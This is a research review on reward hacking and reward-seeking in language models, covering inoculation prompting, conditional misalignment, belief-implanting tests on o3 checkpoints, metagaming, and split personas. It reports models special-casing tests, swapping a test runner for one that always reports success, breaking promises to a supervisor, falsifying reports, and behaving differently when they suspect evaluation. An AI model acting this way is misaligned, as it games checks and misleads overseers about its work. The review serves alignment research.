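The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so that only special-casing could pass them all. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model special-cased the tests in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the reasoning and code in these examples, either with the original system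 prompt or without it.

Both models were trained on the same honest answers, and only the prompt before those answers differed. The model trained with the original prompt hacked less than before, as one would expect. The model trained without it hacked more, even on new problems of the same type.

The reasoning in the text probably explains the increase. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the honest examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered writing special cases before writing a correct function. Such reasoning is less likely without the prompt, so training without the prompt has to change the model more to produce it.

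A model that fit the data exactly would never hack, because none of the examples contains a hack. The increase is possible because a short training run can change the model's reasoning faster than it changes what the model does after that reasoning. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two models that, before training, reason about tests at different rates.

| Model | Reasons about tests | Hacks after such reasoning | Hacks otherwise | Hacks overall |
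|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before training | 10% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| Second model, before training | 60% | 40% | 2% | 25% |
| Either model, after training | 50% | 25% | 1% | 13% |

Training makes hacking less likely whether or not the model has reasoned about tests. But it also makes the first model reason about tests so much more often that its overall hacking rate doubles, while the second model's rate falls by half. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. One reader predicted that much longer training would eventually reduce hacking in every model, which also follows from this account.

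Readers proposed several other explanations, including that the judge model had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check by hand, and that they had found only two or three missed hacks, which they removed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task that didn't need a judge.

Another proposal was that filtering had changed the mix of problems. If it removed the problems where the model readily hacks, the rest might be those where the model at most talks about a hack. But with ten samples per problem, most problems should have had at least one honest answer to keep. Filtering could still have favoured some kinds of reasoning within a problem.

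A third possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated text. For instance, a model trained on number sequences written by an owl-loving model can come to prefer owls. Subliminal learning usually requires the two models to be closely related, so Azarbal and colleagues checked whether the hacking result carried over to other models. In every model they tried, training without the prompt produced more hacking than training with it. They concluded that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

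Sampling from the current model doesn't prevent subliminal transfer when another model's scores determine which tokens are reinforced. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned teacher score tokens that a student model had written in response to harmless prompts. The student became misaligned, more so than students trained with SFT on the teacher's answers.

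Turner took the experiment as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that this view combines two claims. The first is that training on an answer reinforces the written reasoning before it, which is true almost by definition when the reasoning is part of the training text. The second is that training reinforces the hidden computation that produced the text. The experiment mainly tests the first claim, and the earlier example with two circuits shows why the second doesn't follow from it. Several readers asked for a comparison with training on the code alone, which would have helped to show how much the reasoning mattered.

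Azarbal and colleagues also reported that training on honest answers without the system prompt that asked for hacks produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks, which kept the prompt. Other experiments have shown that such a prompt can reduce what a model learns from bad examples, so the comparison is less striking than it sounds.

### Asking for the bad behavior

Two groups independently developed this method in 2025 and called it *inoculation prompting*. The trainer leaves the bad answers unchanged but adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior. People later use the model without that instruction.

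In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, the model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, although every training example was a hack. They suggest that it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts isn't enough on its own to produce the effect.

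A toy model shows why instructing a model to hack during training could reduce hacking when the instruction is absent. Suppose the log-odds of hacking are a without the instruction and a + b with it, and the model initially hacks 5% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it. If it is trained on hacks without the instruction until it hacks 99% of the time, it will also hack 99% of the time in use. If the instruction is included in training, the log-odds need to rise much less to reach 99%. Gradient steps divide that rise equally between a and b, so the rate without the instruction reaches only 15%. Training with an unrelated instruction that leaves the initial rate at 5% raises the rate without the instruction to about 70%.

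In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that an instruction makes the training text less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In four of the five cases they tested, instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training also tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The toy model can't account for the exception, the Qwen model, which never hacked in response to any of the instructions before training but was still inoculated successfully.

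Tan and colleagues also applied the method to the *School of Reward Hacks* data. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, GPT-4.1 showed much less emergent misalignment after training, but it still gamed scoring rules without the prompt. The instruction had stopped the model from learning a broad lesson about the assistant's character, but not from learning how to answer such requests. This counters a concern raised in a discussion of *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* that inoculation might only appear to work because it reduces learning overall.

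Hacking and malice can therefore come apart. The hacking that remains needn't be reward-seeking either, since belief transfer could also produce it.

The instruction can also become a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against learning from insecure code seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers that the original model didn't give when the prompt was a harmless one, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking. The toy model is similar in that it hacks 99% of the time when the instruction returns, but it doesn't explain why quite different prompts have the same effect.

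Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether training on a model's own outputs would prevent this. They asked GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and trained it on those answers with the same instruction in the prompt. Training on unfiltered samples would have had almost no effect, so they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". When given the instruction again, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on Qwen's answers. Harmless or opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't work reliably.

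In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether developers could inoculate a model by changing its beliefs before training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to approve of hacking, defended that view in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. They then trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests until it hacked almost every time.

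The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment. After learning to hack, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures (higher is worse), while models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompts during GRPO kept models without the documents close to those that never learned to hack. (Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in a replication with other models.) A model can therefore express a belief consistently without that belief shaping what it learns from later training, so there is reason to be cautious about tests that rely on implanted beliefs.

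### Learning from winners or from pairs

The choice between SFT and preference training can also affect how far a behavior spreads. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing the supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then wrote answers with and without instructions to exploit these biases. The researchers trained one copy with SFT on the high-scoring answers and another with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. They left five of the biases out of both the SFT and DPO data.

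DPO made the model exploit both the trained biases and the five held-out ones more often. SFT made it exploit the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before this stage.

A flaw in the filtering could explain the difference. Suppose chocolate is a held-out bias, but the filter misses some recipes without chocolate. SFT on these recipes teaches the model to leave chocolate out. In DPO, the preferred and rejected answers would usually both lack chocolate, so its absence has little effect on the gradient, and the model learns from the other biases that only the preferred answer exploits. If this explanation is right, cleaner data might let SFT generalise too. The experiment shows that training on high-scoring answers alone can produce different behaviour from training on the same answers paired with worse ones, but it can't show that DPO is inherently better at teaching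 a general objective.

### Training on the same rollouts

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained one copy of a model with RL and another with SFT on the same rollouts, and then compared their motives. Denison and colleagues used both PPO and expert iteration, but each method sampled its own rollouts.

The closest comparison is *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) used RL to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments with exploitable graders. Both models learned to hack without first being taught about the exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

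Both models sought reward more often than before on new tasks, especially on coding tasks or when the scoring rule was obvious. Elsewhere they rarely looked for ways to get more reward. In a maze task, for example, they usually didn't search the computer for the file that computed their reward, though they exploited it the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a toolkit of hacks and a slight drive to use them. They think a general desire for reward would have produced more even gains across tasks, though they concede that a longer or better-tuned run might have produced such a desire.

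Neither model became broadly misaligned after RL, but both did after SFT on a different dataset of bad behavior. Partway through RL, adding a prompt that called reward hacking evil (the opposite of inoculation) didn't make them misaligned either. The prompt briefly lowered reward, and then the models went back to hacking.

The training text differed as well as the method, so the contrast doesn't show that SFT gives models worse motives than RL. RL reinforced hacks the models had written in their own style, while the SFT data came from elsewhere and may have portrayed a different character. One suggestion in discussion of the results was that on-policy training better preserves a model's existing character.

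In a direct test, researchers would save every rollout from an RL run and train a second copy of the starting model with SFT on the passing ones, using the same prompts in the same order. They could then give each copy opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards and measure how much its behavior changes. If only the RL copy followed the grader, the difference would have to come from the failed rollouts, the weights on the samples or the timing of the samples. If both copies did, the text of the passing rollouts would be enough to pass on the tendency, but RL might still have been necessary to produce that text.

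## Measurements of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the belief-changing test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved from early to late in an RL run that aimed to improve its capabilities. None had gone through safety training. If RL teaches a model to follow its grader, later checkpoints should respond more strongly when their beliefs about the grader change.

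### Implanting opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues did this, both the early and the late checkpoint shifted towards the stated preference. But the size of the shift depended on where in the prompt the statement appeared, and neither checkpoint consistently showed the larger effect. With the statement in the user's message, the gap in the grader's favor over users was 56 points at the early checkpoint and 69 at the late one, while the gap over OpenAI's leadership was 50 points at the early checkpoint and 48 at the late one. In other positions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

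They suspect that the late checkpoint spent too much effort guessing what the test was for. In one hand-picked transcript, it worked out that the grader would reward double quotes, but then speculated that the real test was whether it would side with OpenAI's leadership, and used single quotes. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general.

The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model's weights. A language model wrote thousands of documents set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) to ordinary loops. The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoint on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. In one document, the script of a code-review video, an engineer reports that 96% of solutions with comprehensions pass the graders' quality checks. In another, from a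 different set, executives explain why OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotes. The researchers tried to exclude any description of models acting on such preferences.

Each test needs two copies of the checkpoint. For one copy, the grader G prefers a feature f and an opposing authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of a copy's programs that contain f, then

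grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the opponent, with equal numbers of tokens on each side.

Raw gaps between rates have little room to grow when a feature is already very common or very rare, so the researchers replace each rate R with its log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)], when computing averages. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% are both about 0.4.

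The features were whether the code used comprehensions or loops, whether it used double or single quotes, and which of two ways it handled errors. The opposition came from users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law on coding style.

### Checking the method on known cases

Nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues built three models with known loyalties. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to serve one of three authorities: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the rollouts in which it did so, then had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove the instruction and present the loyalty as its own wish. SFT on the edited rollouts produced one model loyal to each authority.

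On short Python tasks, every model favored the authority it had learned to please. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing model favored the grader over users by 81 points, compared with 29 for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. Training had no RL stage, so supervised training on selected and edited rollouts can make a model follow its grader.

The results for the user-pleasing model were less convincing, because it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of coding tasks. But the unmodified model leaned further that way, so the method did detect the direction of the change. This suggests that differences between models are more reliable than the gap for any one model. If the documents about graders were more believable or memorable than the others, every gap would be too high, but that wouldn't explain a rise from one checkpoint to the next.

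### The o3 run

For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on four sets of coding tasks from the validation and ten sets of moral or safety dilemmas. The dilemmas also required the model to write code, such as a function that files a compliance report. The researchers scored only the style of the code.

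Averaged over all 14, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed comparatively little when both authorities were drawn from users, leadership and EU law. The table gives the probability that the grader's gap grew between the two checkpoints.

| Tasks | Against users | Against leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
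| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Multi-step coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trend is clear on average but not on every kind of task, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The probabilities account only for the limited number of programs in each sample, not for how much a second RL run might differ, and the researchers fine-tuned only once per setting. In a check on a smaller model, five repeats of one fine-tuning setting gave rates within six points of each other, although the five document sets overlapped by more than 80%.

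### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In this task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish some code. To get the permissions it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

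| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Relative to the second belief, the first multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The gap was also small early and large late in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

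Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, and nearly all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. One would expect this from a model that already assumed, after a long run of tasks with outcome-based rewards, that finishing is what counts. It also means that such a model's good behavior could depend on whether it expects to be graded.

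### Models that had learned to hack

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to game unit tests through RL, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in training either model. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had internalized its training more.

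The gpt-oss model seems to have learned something general about satisfying graders, at least when it writes code. A narrow habit of special-casing tests can't explain the larger gaps, because the documents never mentioned the exploits and the choice between comprehensions and loops is unrelated to those exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to hack, also found the clearest reward-seeking on coding tasks and much less on other tasks.

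Results on Kimi K2.5 are less certain. On the promise task, some of its gaps were small or negative, partly because both versions almost never used one of the two error-handling styles. There is also little reason to expect Kimi K2.5 to treat OpenAI's leadership as its developer.

### What models write about graders

In their metagaming report for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model's written reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario increased during the o3 run, on both safety tests and hard engineering tasks. On the safety tests, the share of rollouts in which the model suspected its safety was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training run included no safety environments. The model also developed its own terms for whoever was judging it, increasingly using "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator".

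In a task about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives mattered more. Talk of evaluation increased over training when the model learned that scoring too high on a quiz would block its deployment, but not when scoring too low would block it.

However, metagaming increased without a matching increase in misbehavior. In one survey task, the model reasoned increasingly about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare during this part of the run. Højmark and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the early and late checkpoints. The late one searched for grading files more often in tasks designed to tempt it, but it didn't say more often that it was trying to satisfy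 a grader. Counting such remarks would have missed the trend that the belief test found.

Researchers who studied these checkpoints also built a toy environment to test how the model responds to a bare hint about reward. The prompt tells the model which kind of number to output, but includes a hint that the opposite kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language, which it decoded by reasoning alone. It still sometimes followed the hint when explicitly told not to exploit it, and when warned that people would review its reasoning, a warning it sometimes dismissed as a bluff.

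One reader took this openness as a sign that the model wanted only reward on the current episode, since a schemer would have hidden its interest in reward. A researcher familiar with the checkpoints disagreed, arguing that capabilities training had never punished the model for looking misaligned, so even a schemer would have had little reason to hide it. The model's reasoning was also so tangled that it could support almost any interpretation. The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers secretly wanted it to use the hint.

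### Awareness that models don't write down

A model can know about its grader without mentioning it, so Anthropic has looked for traces of this knowledge in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarize the findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from safer ones, and the difference grew over training.

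Anthropic also tested whether the representation of the grader affected Fable 5's behavior. When researchers suppressed it, the model earned less reward in training environments, which is better evidence of an effect than a correlation would be. But the changes in behavior were mostly superficial. The model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and it showed no large increase in misbehavior. Most of its awareness of grading looked like a passive belief that somebody would grade the work, although in some cases it seemed to act deliberately to satisfy a presumed grader. The representation was less active in deployment than in training.

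These measurements come from another company's models and use different tools, so they make it less likely that the o3 trend is a quirk of one model or of the documents. They don't replicate the trend, though, because a model can be aware of its grader without putting the grader's wishes above anyone else's.

### Reasoning about the update itself

A model might also choose an answer because of how training will then change the model. Apollo Research reported this kind of reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026).

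Suppose a model believes that one answer is right but expects the grader to reward another. It might give the answer it expects to be rewarded so that training doesn't change its general honesty. The model would then be seeking reward as a means to an end, but the belief test would give the same result as for a model that wants reward for its own sake.

### Other ways to get the same gap

Suppose RL had taught o3 the simple rule of meeting the grading criteria whenever it knows them. The test prompts contained no criteria about coding style, so o3 could apply the rule only by recalling criteria from the documents. It would show a large gap and would count as reward-seeking, because its behavior would depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it need not have reward as a goal. The gap can't show whether the model has a trained reflex for meeting known criteria or a plan to score well.

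The method does rule out the possibility that a model simply includes whatever a scoring rule mentions, because both copies of a checkpoint are given text about both styles and differ only in which style is matched with which authority. That simpler habit partly explained the behavior of the *School of Reward Hacks* models.

A more serious problem is that when the o3 checkpoints wrote about the documents at all, they almost always recalled the grader's preference and almost never anyone else's. If graders come to mind more easily during coding, a model that follows whichever preference it remembers will seem to side with the grader. Recall also improved over the run. Among the longest reasoning traces on the ten dilemma tasks, the share that mentioned the documents' preferences rose from about 1% to 11%.

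Højmark and colleagues therefore recalculated the gaps using only rollouts in which the model recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still almost certainly grew (probability at least 0.997 against each opponent), so better recall alone probably doesn't explain the trend. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's rollouts on any of the dilemma tasks, and it doesn't correct for the model remembering the grader more often than its opponent. The researchers suggest, but haven't yet run, a test that sets the grader against Python's official style guide, which has an even closer connection to coding.

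### Beliefs about everyone else

The preliminary experiments, which used documents about a single authority, show how strong belief transfer can be. When the researchers gave their leadership-pleasing model documents about only the invented EU law, it reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the law, and it changed its code to please the leadership. The shifts in behavior were about equally large whichever authority the documents described, so they could not show which authority a model was trying to please until the researchers gave the second authority an opposite preference.

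Even then, some of the measured gap could come from an attempt to please users. When asked directly, all four o3 checkpoints identified the grader's preference almost perfectly and the opponent's at high rates, with no trend over training. But answering a question is easier than recalling the fact while writing code. A model that remembers that the grader likes comprehensions but forgets that users prefer loops may again assume that users agree with the grader, and write comprehensions to please them.

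The promise task provides some evidence against this. In one hand-picked rollout, the late checkpoint distinguished OpenAI's leadership from the grader. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

Forgetting was worse in some of the gpt-oss models. After training on opposing documents, the leadership-pleasing model correctly identified EU law's preference only 27% of the time. It could learn the fact, since it was right 100% of the time after training on the EU documents alone. In some of its wrong answers, the model recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's. A model's motivations can therefore affect its answers to questions about its beliefs, which makes it harder to check whether training has implanted a belief.

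A model might also realize that the documents are fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 rollouts for written doubts and found one. In it, a hacking model wondered whether its information about grading was a red herring. The search could not detect doubts that models didn't write down. In a discussion of the results, a researcher on the project expected the method to become less reliable as models get better at noticing inconsistencies in their own knowledge. The researcher also thought developers could probably train current models to spot implanted facts.

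### After safety training

The published belief tests on o3 cover only checkpoints from before safety training, so they don't show how much of the grader gap remained in the released model. The metagaming report does compare the late checkpoint's reasoning with the released o3's. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with metagaming and, where OpenAI reports it, the percentage with misaligned actions.

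| Task | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, after | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Keeping accurate logs under pressure | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |

The large improvement on the log task has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to distinguish between these explanations. Both numbers got worse on the quiz.

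Other results also suggest that safety training doesn't always remove the tendency. As one reader of the study by Højmark and colleagues pointed out, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b had already undergone safety training and still leaned towards the grader. GPT-5.5, another safety-trained model, also tended to follow the grader when the prompt stated the grader's preference. But when the conflict was in the user's message, adding one line that hinted at a hidden task changed gaps of 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5. GPT-5.5 may have recognized the test and chosen against the grader for that reason, so the negative gaps don't rule out a tendency to follow graders.

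OpenAI has also seen safety-trained models reason more about the reward process when given further capabilities training, although it hasn't studied this in depth. The order of safety and capabilities training may therefore matter.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. Those figures cover only written reasoning, and a user's request usually gives a model much less reason to think about graders than a test does.

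### A different persona for each setting

*RL creates split personas* (2026) proposes an explanation for why some models hack aggressively in some settings and seem well behaved in others. It builds on Anthropic's persona selection model, which holds that a pretrained language model can play a vast range of characters and that later training strengthens and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. According to the essay, heavy RL makes the choice of character depend on the setting, so the model adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there. A persona includes values and beliefs, such as the belief that the current task is a simulation. The essay presents no new experiments and describes the idea as far from proven.

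An experiment quoted in the discussion of *RL creates split personas* fits this account well. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of real reward hacks. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, did whatever it believed would score well on the current episode, even if that was harmful or deceptive. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested grading, and it showed no sign of the broad malice seen in emergent misalignment.

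Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Conditional misalignment*, described a simpler case of a split in a model's behavior in an interview with Qureshi. A model trained on both harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes generally behaved well, but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Evans thinks reward hacking may similarly come from a motive that training never fully integrated into the assistant persona.

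The account does not explain as easily why models write more about graders as RL goes on. One suggestion is that a model that thinks of itself as good needs to rationalize the bad things that RL has rewarded, and "the grader wants this" is a convenient reason. But the Fable 5 experiment suggests that reasoning about graders also raises reward when no bad behavior is involved. Rationalization could still be part of the explanation.

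The split-persona account does not really conflict with the belief test, since Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking almost entirely on short coding tasks and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Repeating the measurement in ordinary conversation, with documents about what graders of conversation reward, would help show whether reward-seeking extends beyond coding. If the gap were large in code and close to zero in conversation, RL would have taught the model to seek reward in settings that resemble its training. Similar gaps in both would suggest a more general motive.

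### The missing comparison

None of these measurements shows whether RL produces more reward-seeking than supervised training on the same successful rollouts. The closest evidence comes from the two altered versions of gpt-oss-120b. SFT gave the grader-pleasing model a gap of 81 points against users, and RL gave the hacking model a gap of 83. But the SFT data contained edited reasoning in which the model stated a wish to please graders, whereas the RL model learned its behavior from test results.

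No one appears to have run the direct test, which would apply the same measurement to an RL model and an RFT model trained on matched rollouts. The documents from the o3 study are public, so an outside group could run this test with an open-weight model. Training another copy on only passing rollouts that never mention the grader would also be useful. If that copy's grader gap still grew, something other than written reasoning about graders would have to be passing on at least part of the tendency.
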